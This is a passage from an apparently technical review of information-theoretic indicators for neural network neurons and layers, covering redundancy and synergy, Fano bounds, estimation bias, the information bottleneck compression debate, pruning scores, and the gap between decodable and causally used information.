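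They also retrained networks from their initial weights using only the most synergistic group of neurons in each layer. These networks lost less accuracy than networks built from random neurons or from the neurons with the highest individual mutual information. Choosing neurons by individual mutual information did no better than choosing them at random. This supports choosing neurons as a group, but not necessarily by synergy, because they didn't test a group chosen for its joint class information, which would also avoid duplicates.

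The data can hardly explain the disagreement about depth, because both groups used MNIST and computed their measures on images held out from training. But their networks differed in width. Amjad and colleagues' MNIST layers had 100 neurons, which leaves far more room for duplicates than the 20 in Clauw and colleagues' layers. Amjad and colleagues also found hardly any redundancy in their FashionMNIST networks, which had 20 neurons per layer. Width might therefore explain why Clauw and colleagues saw little redundancy in the last layer, but not why they saw more in the first, which was equally wide. Gutknecht and colleagues' networks were even narrower, and their deeper layers had more redundancy about the class.

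The measure is the more likely cause. The O-information treats the class as just one more variable, so it also counts relationships among the neurons that have nothing to do with the class. Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, derive an identity that separates the two:

$$\Omega(T,Y) = \Big[\sum_j I(T_j;Y) - I(T;Y)\Big] + \Omega(T \mid Y).$$

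The expression in brackets is the balance between redundant and synergistic information that the neurons carry about the class. The last term is the O-information among the neurons within each class, averaged over the classes. It is zero for two neurons but can dominate when there are more.

Suppose three identical on/off neurons respond to the brightness of an image's background, which is unrelated to which of two equally likely classes the image belongs to. Each neuron is on for half the images. Together with the class, the neurons have an entropy of 2 bits, and the O-information is $2 \times 2 + 3 \times (1 - 2) + (1 - 1) = 1$ bit. The group therefore counts as redundant, although its neurons carry no information about the class. First-layer neurons all read the same pixels, so a feature such as stroke thickness could easily make many of their activations vary together. If so, the first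 layer would count as redundant in Clauw and colleagues' analysis even if its neurons did not duplicate information about the digit.

Another difference is that their entropy estimator reshapes each variable to follow a normal distribution and then uses only the correlations between pairs of variables. An exclusive-or pair has no such correlations, so its estimated O-information would be 0 instead of −1 bit. The estimator can still detect another kind of synergy, in which one neuron carries a class signal plus noise and a second carries only the noise, so the next layer can subtract it. The method also appears to treat the digit label as a number, which would make a 3 more similar to a 4 than to an 8.

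The most redundant and most synergistic groups are extremes, and a layer can contain both. Neither shows what is typical of the layer, which the ablation curves and $\bar r$ describe. Computing the bracket and the within-class term separately for the same groups of neurons would show whether the first layer's redundancy concerns the class or only the neurons' common input.

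## Measuring the information in a whole layer

The layer claim rests on one number for all the neurons in a layer taken together. If $T = (T_1, \dots, T_n)$ stands for the outputs of the layer's $n$ neurons and $Y$ for the true class, layer information is

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T).$$

The mutual information between a layer's joint activations and the class label measures how much reading the whole layer at once reduces uncertainty about the class. Unlike the sum of the single-neuron scores, it accounts for redundancy and synergy between neurons, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the class label (3.32 bits for ten equally frequent classes).

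### Why layer information cannot rise with depth

Each layer computes its outputs only from those of the layer before, so it can pass on or lose information about the class but cannot add any. This is the data processing inequality. To prove it for a layer $T$ and the next layer $T'$, one can expand their joint information about the class in two ways:

$$I(T,T';Y) = I(T;Y) + I(T';Y \mid T) = I(T';Y) + I(T;Y \mid T').$$

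Since $T'$ is a function of $T$, it has nothing to add once $T$ is known, and $I(T';Y \mid T)$ is zero. That leaves $I(T;Y) = I(T';Y) + I(T;Y \mid T')$, which is at least $I(T';Y)$. Applying this from the input $X$ through $L$ hidden layers to the predicted class $\hat Y$ gives

$$H(Y) \geq I(X;Y) \geq I(T^{1};Y) \geq \dots \geq I(T^{L};Y) \geq I(\hat Y;Y).$$

In a network with skip connections, the chain holds only if the signals that bypass a layer count as part of it.

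Single neurons can still become more informative from layer to layer. Suppose the first layer is an exclusive-or pair, with outputs $a$ and $b$ that are each 0 or 1, and the class depends on whether they differ. Two more ReLU layers can bring the answer into one neuron:

| Layer | Outputs | Class information of each neuron (bits) | Layer information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 1 |
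| 2 | $\max(0, a-b)$ and $\max(0, b-a)$ | 0.31 | 1 |
| 3 | The sum of layer 2's outputs | 1 | 1 |

The inequality applies to a layer's exact outputs, and estimates from quantized outputs can violate it. If a ReLU neuron outputs 5 for class 3 and 1 for the other nine classes, it is always on, so recording only whether it is on or off gives an estimate of 0 bits of class information. A neuron in the next layer that subtracts 2 from this output is on only for class 3, so the estimate rises to 0.469 bits, although the exact outputs carry 0.469 bits in both layers.

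### How much accuracy a given amount of information allows

Fano's inequality limits the accuracy of any classifier that reads the layer. Suppose the classifier is right for a share $a$ of the images, and there are $M$ equally frequent classes. Someone who knows its prediction could find the true class in two steps. Learning whether the prediction is right takes at most $h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ bits on average. If it is wrong, picking out the true class from the other $M-1$ takes at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits more. So $H(Y \mid T)$ is at most $h(a) + (1-a)\log_2(M-1)$, and therefore

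$$I(T;Y) \geq \log_2 M - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2(M-1).$$

For ten classes, this gives the following minimum values:

| Accuracy (%) | Layer information needed (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.74 |
| 58 | 1.01 |
| 90 | 2.54 |
| 99 | 3.21 |

A layer that carries one bit of information about ten equally common classes can therefore support an accuracy of up to about 58 percent. It reaches this limit if its outputs indicate the right class about 58 percent of the time and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine.

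A classifier that reads only one on/off neuron with 1 bit does much worse. The neuron has two states, so the classifier can give only two answers and is right for at most two of the ten classes, or 20 percent of the images.

The best possible reader of a layer with 1 bit of information about the class is at least 20 percent accurate. Given an output $t$, the most probable class has a probability of at least $2^{-H(Y \mid T=t)}$. Averaging over the outputs gives a best accuracy of at least $2^{-H(Y \mid T)}$, which is $2^{-2.32} \approx 0.20$. The same amount of information can thus support 20 to 58 percent accuracy, depending on how it is spread over the classes.

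Fano's inequality can also be used to check published estimates. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, cites a study that estimated about 1 bit of class information in the last layer of an MNIST network with 96.93 percent accuracy. That accuracy requires about 3 bits, so the estimate must have been far too low.

### Why high layer information is not enough

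By the data processing inequality, no layer has more class information than the pixels, but nobody would call the pixels a classifier. The class also has to be in a form that the rest of the network can read. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, make this precise by splitting the average cross-entropy loss into three parts. If $g(Y \mid T)$ stands for the probabilities that the network computes from $T$, then

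$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{ambiguous images}} + \underbrace{I(X;Y) - I(T;Y)}_{\text{information lost}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T\, D\big(p(Y \mid T) \,\|\, g(Y \mid T)\big)}_{\text{readout error}}.$$

The network cannot change the ambiguity of the images. The middle term is the class information lost between the input and $T$. The readout error measures how far the network's probabilities are from the best ones obtainable from $T$. An untrained network may lose almost no class information and still perform at chance because its readout error is large.

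The equation also provides a lower bound on layer information that requires no bins. The first two terms add up to $H(Y \mid T)$, and the readout error cannot be negative, so

$$I(T;Y) \geq H(Y) - \text{loss},$$

with the loss in bits. If a ten-class network has an average test loss of 0.30 nats, or 0.43 bits, every one of its hidden layers carries at least 2.89 bits.

The information a hidden layer carries about the class varies little among accurate networks. With ten equally common classes and 99 percent accuracy, it is between 3.21 and 3.32 bits in every hidden layer. Even perfect measurements would be of little use for ranking these networks, and the usual estimation errors are larger than the whole range.

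### When every image has its own pattern

A layer of 100 on/off neurons has about $10^{30}$ possible patterns, which causes the same problem as very fine bins do for a single neuron. With 10,000 test images, almost every image has its own pattern, so the estimated layer information is close to the full 3.32 bits regardless of what the network has learned.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* tracks this problem with occupancy, the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of images. The researchers trained small networks on MNIST images, each reduced to its coordinates along the first ten principal components (the directions in which the images vary most). Each network had three equally wide hidden layers, and each pattern covered all three.

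| Neurons per layer | Occupancy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.998 |

Standard bias corrections did not solve the problem. Where occupancy exceeded 0.9, the correction used for single neurons subtracted 5.4 bits on average and made the estimates negative. Three more elaborate corrections left the estimates within 0.07 bits of the label entropy on average.

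Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the error either, because the estimates agreed best where they were most biased. Estimates from different random starts had a standard deviation of 0.025 bits where occupancy was above 0.3, compared with 0.148 bits where it was below 0.05.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, give the rule of thumb that about 800 inputs are enough to estimate the entropy of the patterns of seven on/off neurons, and 10,000 for ten. They tested this on simulated neurons that switched on and off independently. With 1,000 samples, the estimated entropy was below the true value from seven or eight neurons onwards and levelled off near $\log_2 1{,}000$, about 10 bits, however many neurons they added.

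These limits apply to the entropy of the patterns. With ten neurons, estimates of class information can still be more than half a bit too high.

### Information about the input

Much of the research on whole layers also measures the mutual information $I(X;T)$ between the input and the layer. In a network without random elements, the input determines the layer's outputs, so $H(T \mid X) = 0$ and $I(X;T)$ equals $H(T)$, the joint entropy of those outputs.

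Class information can never exceed the label entropy. Input information, however, is infinite for continuously varying inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid, because a real number can carry unlimited detail. Treating the dataset as the complete set of inputs makes the value finite but usually uninformative. As Geiger explains, most networks give every image a different set of outputs, so the input information of 10,000 distinct images is $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits, at every stage of training.

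Finite values that change during training therefore generally depend on an added choice, such as a bin width or a level of artificial noise. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) make the same point. If each neuron is counted only as on or off, the layer's information about the input is the entropy of its activation patterns. Wang and Chen proposed this entropy as a measure of accuracy.

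For large convolutional networks, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, replace input information with a reconstruction score, which is easier to measure. They train a decoder to take a layer's output and reconstruct the small patches of activations that the layer's filters read. The score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers.

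Excluding layers whose filters cover a single position, the decoder recovered almost all of the variance at the first layer but only 10 to 40 percent at the last in seven of nine ImageNet networks. Much of this loss comes from the architecture. Recovery was lower where the patches varied in many directions and the layer had few feature maps to represent them, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91. The method scales well and measures how much information a layer preserves, but it uses no labels, so it cannot measure how much of that information concerns the class.

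### The dispute over compression

Interest in the two quantities comes from the information bottleneck theory, which Tishby and Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015. According to the theory, a good hidden layer keeps everything in the input that helps identify the class and discards the rest. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer's class information against its input information during training, in a diagram called the information plane.

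Their network had tanh layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons and had to sort 4,096 artificial inputs into two classes. They divided each neuron's range into 30 bins. Class information rose quickly in a "fitting" phase, and then input information slowly fell in a "compression" phase. They connected compression with generalization, meaning good performance on new inputs.

Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, found no such compression in the hidden layers, and attributed the original result to the way tanh levels off at both ends. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and they presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still did not find the two phases.

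Fixed bins alone can produce this difference. Suppose a neuron has a sum of 1.0 for one image and 1.2 for another, and training then triples its incoming weights and bias.

| | Outputs before | Same bin? | Outputs after | Same bin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, 30 bins from −1 to 1 | 0.762 and 0.834 | No | 0.995 and 0.999 | Yes |
| ReLU, bins of width 0.5 | 1.0 and 1.2 | Yes | 3.0 and 3.6 | No |

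The tanh neuron seems to lose information about the input and the ReLU neuron seems to gain some, although the exact outputs distinguish the two images in every case. Geiger describes the same pattern in real networks, where tanh activations move towards −1 and 1 during training while ReLU activations spread over a wider range.

Geiger's survey covers 20 studies or groups of studies. Six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Some of the ReLU networks did compress, for example when weight decay was probably making many neurons inactive. Geiger concludes that the diagrams mostly show geometry, meaning whether a layer's activations shrink or gather into clusters, and that diagrams from different estimators are not comparable.

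Geiger also finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one. Many wide and convolutional layers keep almost every image distinct even after binning, and their networks still classify very well, so compression, at least as these estimators measure it, can't be necessary for good generalization.

### Networks with a limited set of output values

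One way to avoid artificial bins is to train networks whose neurons have a limited number of possible outputs. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, rounded activations to one of 256 values (8 bits) during training, so the information was calculated from exactly the values that later layers received. The calculation for the artificial task also has no sampling error, because it covers all 4,096 possible inputs.

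In averages over 50 runs, the last hidden layer showed compression with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. The output layer showed compression with both. Binning alone therefore did not explain the compression in the tanh network, though compression was not a general feature of training.

Lorenzen and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons on MNIST. They found a little compression, but these networks were only about 90 percent accurate. Wider networks exceeded 95 percent, but their hidden layers stayed at the maximum for both quantities, so the diagram showed almost nothing about them.

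Nothnagel and Geiger object that such calculations need far more images than MNIST has. Eight neurons with 256 values each have about $10^{19}$ possible patterns. The objection applies to the MNIST results but not to the artificial task.

In their own study, from May 2026, Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose hidden fully connected neurons output only 0 or 1. They used the artificial task, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, varied the architecture and the strength of weight decay, and focused on layers narrow enough for reliable estimates. Compression was common, with input information ending at least 25 percent below its highest value in a large majority of the experiments.

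They then compared the final input information with accuracy, separately for each architecture and layer. If compression helps, the correlation should be negative. It was significantly negative in four of 19 comparisons, significantly positive in 12, and not significant in three. The correlations ranged from −0.761 to 0.857. Two of the positive results come from layers slightly too wide for reliable estimates.

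The sign of the correlation could change even with the same dataset and nearly the same network. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.64 for a standard convolutional network and 0.49 for versions with different widths in the fully connected layers. One reason is that a layer can lose input information by discarding either irrelevant detail or what it needs to identify the class. Strong weight decay can cause the second kind of loss, which lowers accuracy and input information together.

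These comparisons also test Wang and Chen's proposal across networks of differing accuracy, as it requires. In most cases, the entropy of a layer's activation patterns varied with accuracy, but it rose with accuracy in some and fell in others. Entropy therefore doesn't indicate which network is more accurate unless one already knows how the two are related for that architecture and dataset.

### Activation patterns as natural bins

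In a ReLU network, the on/off pattern has a special status, because the network computes a single affine function for all inputs with the same pattern. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, from October 2026, uses these patterns as bins, so nobody has to choose a bin width. Let $\Pi$ be the pattern over all layers up to and including the one under study. Expanding $I(\Pi,T;Y)$ in two ways, as in the proof of the data processing inequality, gives

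$$I(T;Y) = \underbrace{I(\Pi;Y)}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{I(T;Y \mid \Pi)}_{\text{within region}} - \underbrace{I(\Pi;Y \mid T)}_{\text{routing loss}}.$$

Routing information is the class information in the pattern. The within-region term is the additional class information in the sizes of the activations. The routing loss is the class information that is in the pattern but no longer in the layer's outputs.

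Routing information can be lower or higher than layer information. It is lower for the always-on neuron that outputs 5 or 1. The pattern never changes, so routing information is zero and all 0.469 bits are within the region. Routing information is higher in a network whose input is $x = 3$ for one class and $x = -3$ for the other, with equal frequency. Two first-layer neurons compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and a second-layer neuron adds them. The pattern in the first layer identifies the class, so routing information is 1 bit. But the second layer outputs 3 for both classes, so its layer information is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$.

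Routing information can't fall with depth, because each further layer only makes the pattern more detailed. In the narrow MNIST networks, the estimate rose from about 0.95 bits in the first hidden layer to about 2.0 in the third. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which concerns each layer's own outputs.

The researchers compared their estimates with three established methods on the last hidden layers of 75 networks. The correlation was 0.911 with ordinary binning, 0.922 with a method that clusters similar activations, and 0.892 with one based on distances between neighbouring activations.

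The 75 networks came from three datasets with label entropies of 0.95, 2.64 and 3.32 bits, and pooling the datasets makes high correlations easier to obtain. For the 15 MNIST networks alone, the correlations were 0.69, 0.72 and 0.76. The researchers also acknowledge that agreement between estimators can't rule out a shared bias.

In their most revealing test, they trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels. The dataset was artificial and consisted of points in a plane, with seven classes and a label entropy of 2.639 bits. They measured information about the true classes on held-out points.

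| Neurons in each of three layers | Training labels | Accuracy on true classes (%) | Routing information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | 97.9 | 1.949 |
| 5 | Shuffled | 19.6 | 1.411 |
| 25 | True | 99.5 | 2.535 |
| 25 | Shuffled | 15.9 | 2.433 |

The wide network kept 2.433 of 2.639 bits without any useful training. It also had more routing information than the narrow network that was right 97.9 percent of the time.

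Occupancy in the wide shuffled network was 0.245, or about four points per pattern on average, so single-point patterns cannot explain most of the result. Each class occupies its own part of the plane, so under any fine division of the plane into regions, a point's region indicates roughly where it lies and therefore its probable class. The patterns therefore contain information about class that the network has not learned to use.

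When patterns are too fine, the researchers propose merging those whose affine functions have nearly the same weights, even if the constants differ. In the wide shuffled network, merging lowered the estimate only to 2.329 bits.

For the narrow network trained on true labels, by contrast, the on/off patterns understate the layer's information. By Fano's inequality, 97.9 percent accuracy on this dataset requires at least 2.44 bits, but the patterns contain only 1.95. The remaining half a bit must lie in the sizes of the activations, which the patterns don't include.

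### Do information-plane quantities track accuracy?

Cheng, Lian and colleagues give the most direct support for the layer claim in *Evaluating Capability of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification via Information Plane* (2018). They argue that high class information and low input information both go with high accuracy, and they propose using the information plane to choose between networks early in training. But they measured both quantities only at the softmax output, with ten bins per class probability. The extended version, *Utilizing Information Bottleneck to Evaluate the Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), keeps this restriction because binned input information barely changes when a layer has many neurons.

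Their evidence on input information comes from repeated measurements during training. They selected pairs of measurements in which the one with less class information had the higher accuracy, and checked whether it also had less input information. On CIFAR-10 training images, it did in 96 percent of pairs for a 16-layer network but only 56 percent for a network with two convolutional layers.

This test is biased towards their conclusion because both estimates tend to rise with the number of distinct output patterns. The measurement with less class information will therefore often have less input information too, whatever the accuracies. Geiger adds that softmax outputs fall into fewer bins as a network becomes more confident. Confidence and accuracy usually grow together during training, so low input information may only indicate that a network has trained for longer.

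Comparing different trained networks is closer to what the layer claim requires. Three of the six CIFAR-10 networks in the 2018 paper ended training with these values:

| Network | Class information (bits) | Input information (bits) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers | 2.671 | 10.085 | 53.4 |
| Four convolutional layers | 2.840 | 8.761 | 70.5 |
| Six convolutional layers | 2.472 | 4.862 | 78.1 |

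The most accurate network has the least class information of the three. Across all six networks, the rank correlation between class information and accuracy is about 0.5, but six networks are too few to conclude much from this.

The estimate of the fully connected network's class information is probably too high, though. An entropy of 10.085 bits requires at least 1,086 distinct patterns, and with 10,000 images the bias formula for single neurons then gives an error of at least 0.7 bits. A better estimate might put the three networks in the expected order, so the table doesn't refute the claim either.

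Cheng and colleagues also give a counterexample to using class information alone. If a network always predicts the class after the true one on the list, its output has the full 3.32 bits of information about ten equally likely classes, but its accuracy is zero. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the definition of mutual information allows it.

Even if the relationship were reliable at the output, it would have limited practical value there, because estimating class information requires labelled images and the network's outputs for them, which are enough to compute the accuracy directly.

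## Using the indicators for pruning and for explanation

Engineers can use scores for single neurons to prune a network, deleting the lowest-scoring neurons to make it smaller and faster. Researchers can also use the scores to explain how a network classifies. Explanation has a much stricter requirement, because it must be true of the network's computation, while a ranking used for pruning only has to preserve accuracy, whatever the reason it works.

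### Pruning by entropy

He, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Reshaping Deep Neural Network for Fast Decoding by Node-Pruning*, used neuron entropy to shrink speech-recognition networks. They counted a sigmoid neuron as on if its output exceeded 0.5, and aimed to remove neurons that stayed in nearly the same state throughout the training data. (Their printed formula omits entropy's minus sign and would remove the most variable neurons first if taken literally, but their explanation makes the intention clear.) They compared entropy with two other measures, the average size of a neuron's incoming weights and the average size of its outgoing weights.

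One of their networks, which identified the individual sounds of speech, had five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and an error rate of 20.79 percent. Removing 1,000 neurons raised the error rate to around 40 percent, but retraining brought it back to about its original level. After retraining, choosing neurons by any of the three scores generally gave a lower error rate than removing them at random, and outgoing weights gave the lowest, but the differences were roughly one percentage point at most.

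If the network will be retrained, a good score has to identify the neurons that the others can't learn to replace, and there may be few of those.

Riera, Arnau and González (2019), in *(Pen-) Ultimate DNN Pruning*, go further and conclude that only the number of neurons removed matters, not which ones. In a speech network and a small digit classifier, random removal followed by retraining did about as well as ranking neurons by their incoming weights or by how similar their weights were. They extend this conclusion to entropy, but their comparison included neither entropy nor outgoing weights, the best-performing score in He and colleagues' experiment.

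### Ranking within layers or across them

Amjad and colleagues recommend pruning layer by layer when using entropy, class information or KL selectivity, because typical scores differ so much between layers. They add that different scores may suit different layers, and that deeper layers can probably lose more neurons because they are more redundant. Ranking neurons within each layer doesn't determine how many to remove from it, so engineers still need some measure of redundancy.

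They suspected that weight size has the same problem, and *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a clear case in networks whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. Pruning by weight size with a single threshold for the whole network removed nearly all the weights in the deepest layers and almost none in the first three, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers blame weight decay, which had made the deep layers' weights systematically smaller.

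Ranking neurons across layers can work, though. He and colleagues ranked all 14,336 hidden neurons of a larger speech network together by their outgoing weights and removed 6,500. This left only 164 of the 2,048 neurons in the middle layer, but 1,981 in the first hidden layer. After retraining, the network made practically no more errors than before.

*Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) also ranks neurons across layers, using the variance of their activations, and replaces each removed neuron with its mean activation. For a neuron that outputs 1 for a share $p$ of the images and 0 for the rest, the variance is $p(1-p)$. Like entropy, this is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls towards zero on either side, so the two scores rank such neurons identically.

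The argument for variance is that it equals the average squared error from replacing a neuron's output with its mean, but this is only the error in that neuron's own output. If the neuron connects to a neuron in the next layer with weight $w$, the average squared error in the receiving neuron's input sum is $w^2$ times the variance. A neuron with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.1 therefore causes an error of 0.01 when replaced, while one with a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 1 causes an error of 0.25. Pruning by variance alone would remove the second neuron first, although removing it causes 25 times as much squared error in the next layer.

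More recent pruning methods also use mutual information, but most of those that *MI-PRUN* (2026) reviews measure the information that neurons or layers share with one another, rather than the information they carry about the class. This can help find neurons that duplicate others, which class information can't do.

### Weight size as a rival score

Weight size can be calculated from the trained network alone, without images. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a review, describes pruning by weight size as widely used and often surprisingly effective, though methods that estimate the effect on the loss often preserve more accuracy. An indicator that requires thousands of labelled images should therefore do better than weight size to be worth using. Mele and colleagues chose neurons by their activation patterns and left the comparison with weight size for future work.

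Morcos and colleagues took the lack of a positive correlation between selectivity and weight size as further evidence that selectivity doesn't predict importance. This reasoning works only if both measures must be strong predictors of importance.

If two scores have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with importance, their correlation with each other can be as low as

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

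With $r_1 = r_2 = 0.6$, this is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. So two fairly good predictors can be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated, because each may capture a different part of what makes a neuron important. The ablation results are better evidence against selectivity than this comparison.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether large weights are the important ones. Despite the title, they studied individual connection weights, not whole neurons. They ranked the weights by size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only about 25 percent of their weights, compared with 10 percent expected by chance.

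They acknowledge that the accuracy ranking is noisy in large networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while accuracy on 6,000 test images can take only 6,001 values, so huge numbers of weights must tie. The overlap could therefore be low even if weight size were a good predictor.

Changing many weights at once gave clearer results. Adding the same constant to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.2 points. The drop shrank with each successive tenth, to 14.7 points for the second and 1.3 points for the smallest weights. For a random tenth, it was 6.3 points. This supports weight size as a guide to importance, although the pattern was less regular on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. Chen and colleagues ranked weights across the whole network, so some of the effect may come from the layers where large weights are most common.

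They then set weights to zero permanently and retrained the networks for 20 epochs. Without the largest tenth of the weights, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed at about chance level on CIFAR-10. When they removed narrower bands within that tenth, lasting damage was concentrated around the largest 0.1 percent, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other bands. Many large weights are therefore replaceable, but these results give little reason to abandon the normal practice of pruning the smallest weights.

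### The true class and the network's decision

Class information and both selectivity scores compare a neuron's output with the true class, which isn't always the class the network predicts. Suppose two classes are equally frequent, and the network classifies 80 percent of the images in each correctly. A neuron that is on exactly when the true class is 1 has 1 bit of information about the true class but only 0.28 bits about the predicted class. For a neuron that is on exactly when the network predicts class 1, the numbers are reversed. Class information is therefore higher for the first neuron, although the second always matches the network's prediction.

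Researchers can compute the same scores with the predicted class instead of the true class. The scores then show which neurons vary with the network's decisions, right or wrong, but not how well a neuron distinguishes the actual classes.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the last hidden state equals the true class, 0 or 1. The raw output for class 0 is always 0, while the raw output for class 1 is −2 or −1, depending on the true class. The network therefore always predicts class 0, even though the true class can be read perfectly from either the hidden state or the raw outputs. The hidden state has 1 bit of information about the true class and none about the prediction, which never varies.

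Real models can also give a wrong answer when their activations contain the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on trials that a language model had answered wrongly. In one setting, the probe recovered the correct answer 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

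### Information that later layers do not use

A neuron can have high scores even if all its outgoing weights are zero. Trained networks contain less obvious cases of unused information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts the objects in simple images. The model has one set of activations, called a token, for each image patch, plus an extra token from which it computes the answer.

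In the final layers, a linear probe recovered the total count from a single object's token more than 90 percent of the time, but swapping in the corresponding token from an image with a different count didn't change the network's prediction. In the middle layers the swap did change the prediction, even though the probe was much less accurate there. The network's design partly explains this, because information that reaches an object's token after the last exchange between tokens can't affect the answer.

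In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe detects in a language model's activations with what the model uses to answer. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They then split its activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked these twice, once by their weight in a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

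Ablating features that appeared on both lists changed between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and ablating random features changed 1 percent. Over five repeated runs, the gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 10.5 percent versus 5.9 percent. The comparison also favored the shared features, because the researchers had chosen them partly by their estimated effect on the answer.

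*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could decode many facts about the puzzle from the activations, but removing the directions that the probes used had about as much effect as removing random ones. These studies used probes rather than the indicators, but the same problem affects both because both measure what an observer can learn from the activations.

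In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend selectively changing the information and checking whether later activations or the output change as expected. They caution that ablation also triggers compensation elsewhere in the network, by an amount that varies between inputs.

### Averages and single images

Each indicator is a single number for a whole dataset, so it can't show why the network classified a particular image as it did. Take the earlier example of a neuron that is on for 80 percent of the images in class 3 and 5 percent of the others. Its class information of 0.214 bits is the average of $\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid t)}{p(y)}$ over all 12,000 images, but the values for individual images vary widely:

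| Neuron | True class | Number of images | Value for each image (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 3 | 960 | 2.68 |
| On | Another class | 540 | −1.32 |
| Off | 3 | 240 | −2.13 |
| Off | Another class | 10,260 | 0.12 |

A negative value means that the true class is less likely given the neuron's state than without that information. If the network correctly recognizes one of the 240 images of class 3 that leave the neuron off, the neuron's high selectivity can't be the reason.

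The values in the table also depend on how the neuron behaves across the dataset. Even when the neuron is on for an image of class 3, other neurons may be enough to classify it. Testing this requires changing the neuron's output on that image and checking whether the prediction changes.

### The choice of axes

Scores for single neurons depend on treating each neuron as a separate axis of the layer. Let $T$ be the list of a layer's outputs, $R$ a rotation and $W$ the weights into the next layer. Replacing $T$ with $RT$ and $W$ with $WR^\top$ leaves the sums in the next layer the same, because $WR^\top RT = WT$, so the network's predictions don't change. The layer information doesn't change either, because the rotation is reversible. But the scores along the new axes can all be different.

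Suppose neuron 1 outputs 1 for one of two equally frequent classes and −1 for the other, while neuron 2 outputs 1 or −1 at random. Neuron 1 has 1 bit of class information and neuron 2 has none. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives the outputs $(T_1 + T_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(T_1 - T_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Each output is zero for half the images, and its sign identifies the class for the other half, so each has 0.5 bits. The layer still carries 1 bit, but its two outputs are now equally informative, whereas before the rotation one neuron appeared informative and the other useless.

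The axes defined by individual neurons aren't entirely arbitrary, since the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating neurons usually hurt the worst-affected class more than ablating randomly rotated directions. But this doesn't show that neurons are always the best units to study. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still identify the task from the population's activity after excluding the individually selective cells.

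### Testing an intuitive property against function

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers rely too heavily on properties that are easy to understand, such as selectivity, without testing whether the network depends on them. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron" of a language model, which tracks whether a text is positive or negative. When other researchers ablated this neuron, the model could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

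They show how to turn a vague idea about selective neurons into a testable one:

1. "Selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague for any experiment to refute.
2. "If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist" is testable, but finding such neurons doesn't show that the network needs them.
3. "If accuracy depends on selectivity, ablating selective neurons should lower it" makes a prediction about function.
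4. A stronger version predicts where the damage will occur. Ablating a neuron that responds to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and more so if the neuron is more selective. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, ablating a direction that mixes several of them should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos also note that networks in their training experiments classified well with much less class selectivity, and they suggest that studying selectivity in single neurons may be a distraction. However, a network that has learned selective neurons may still depend on them.

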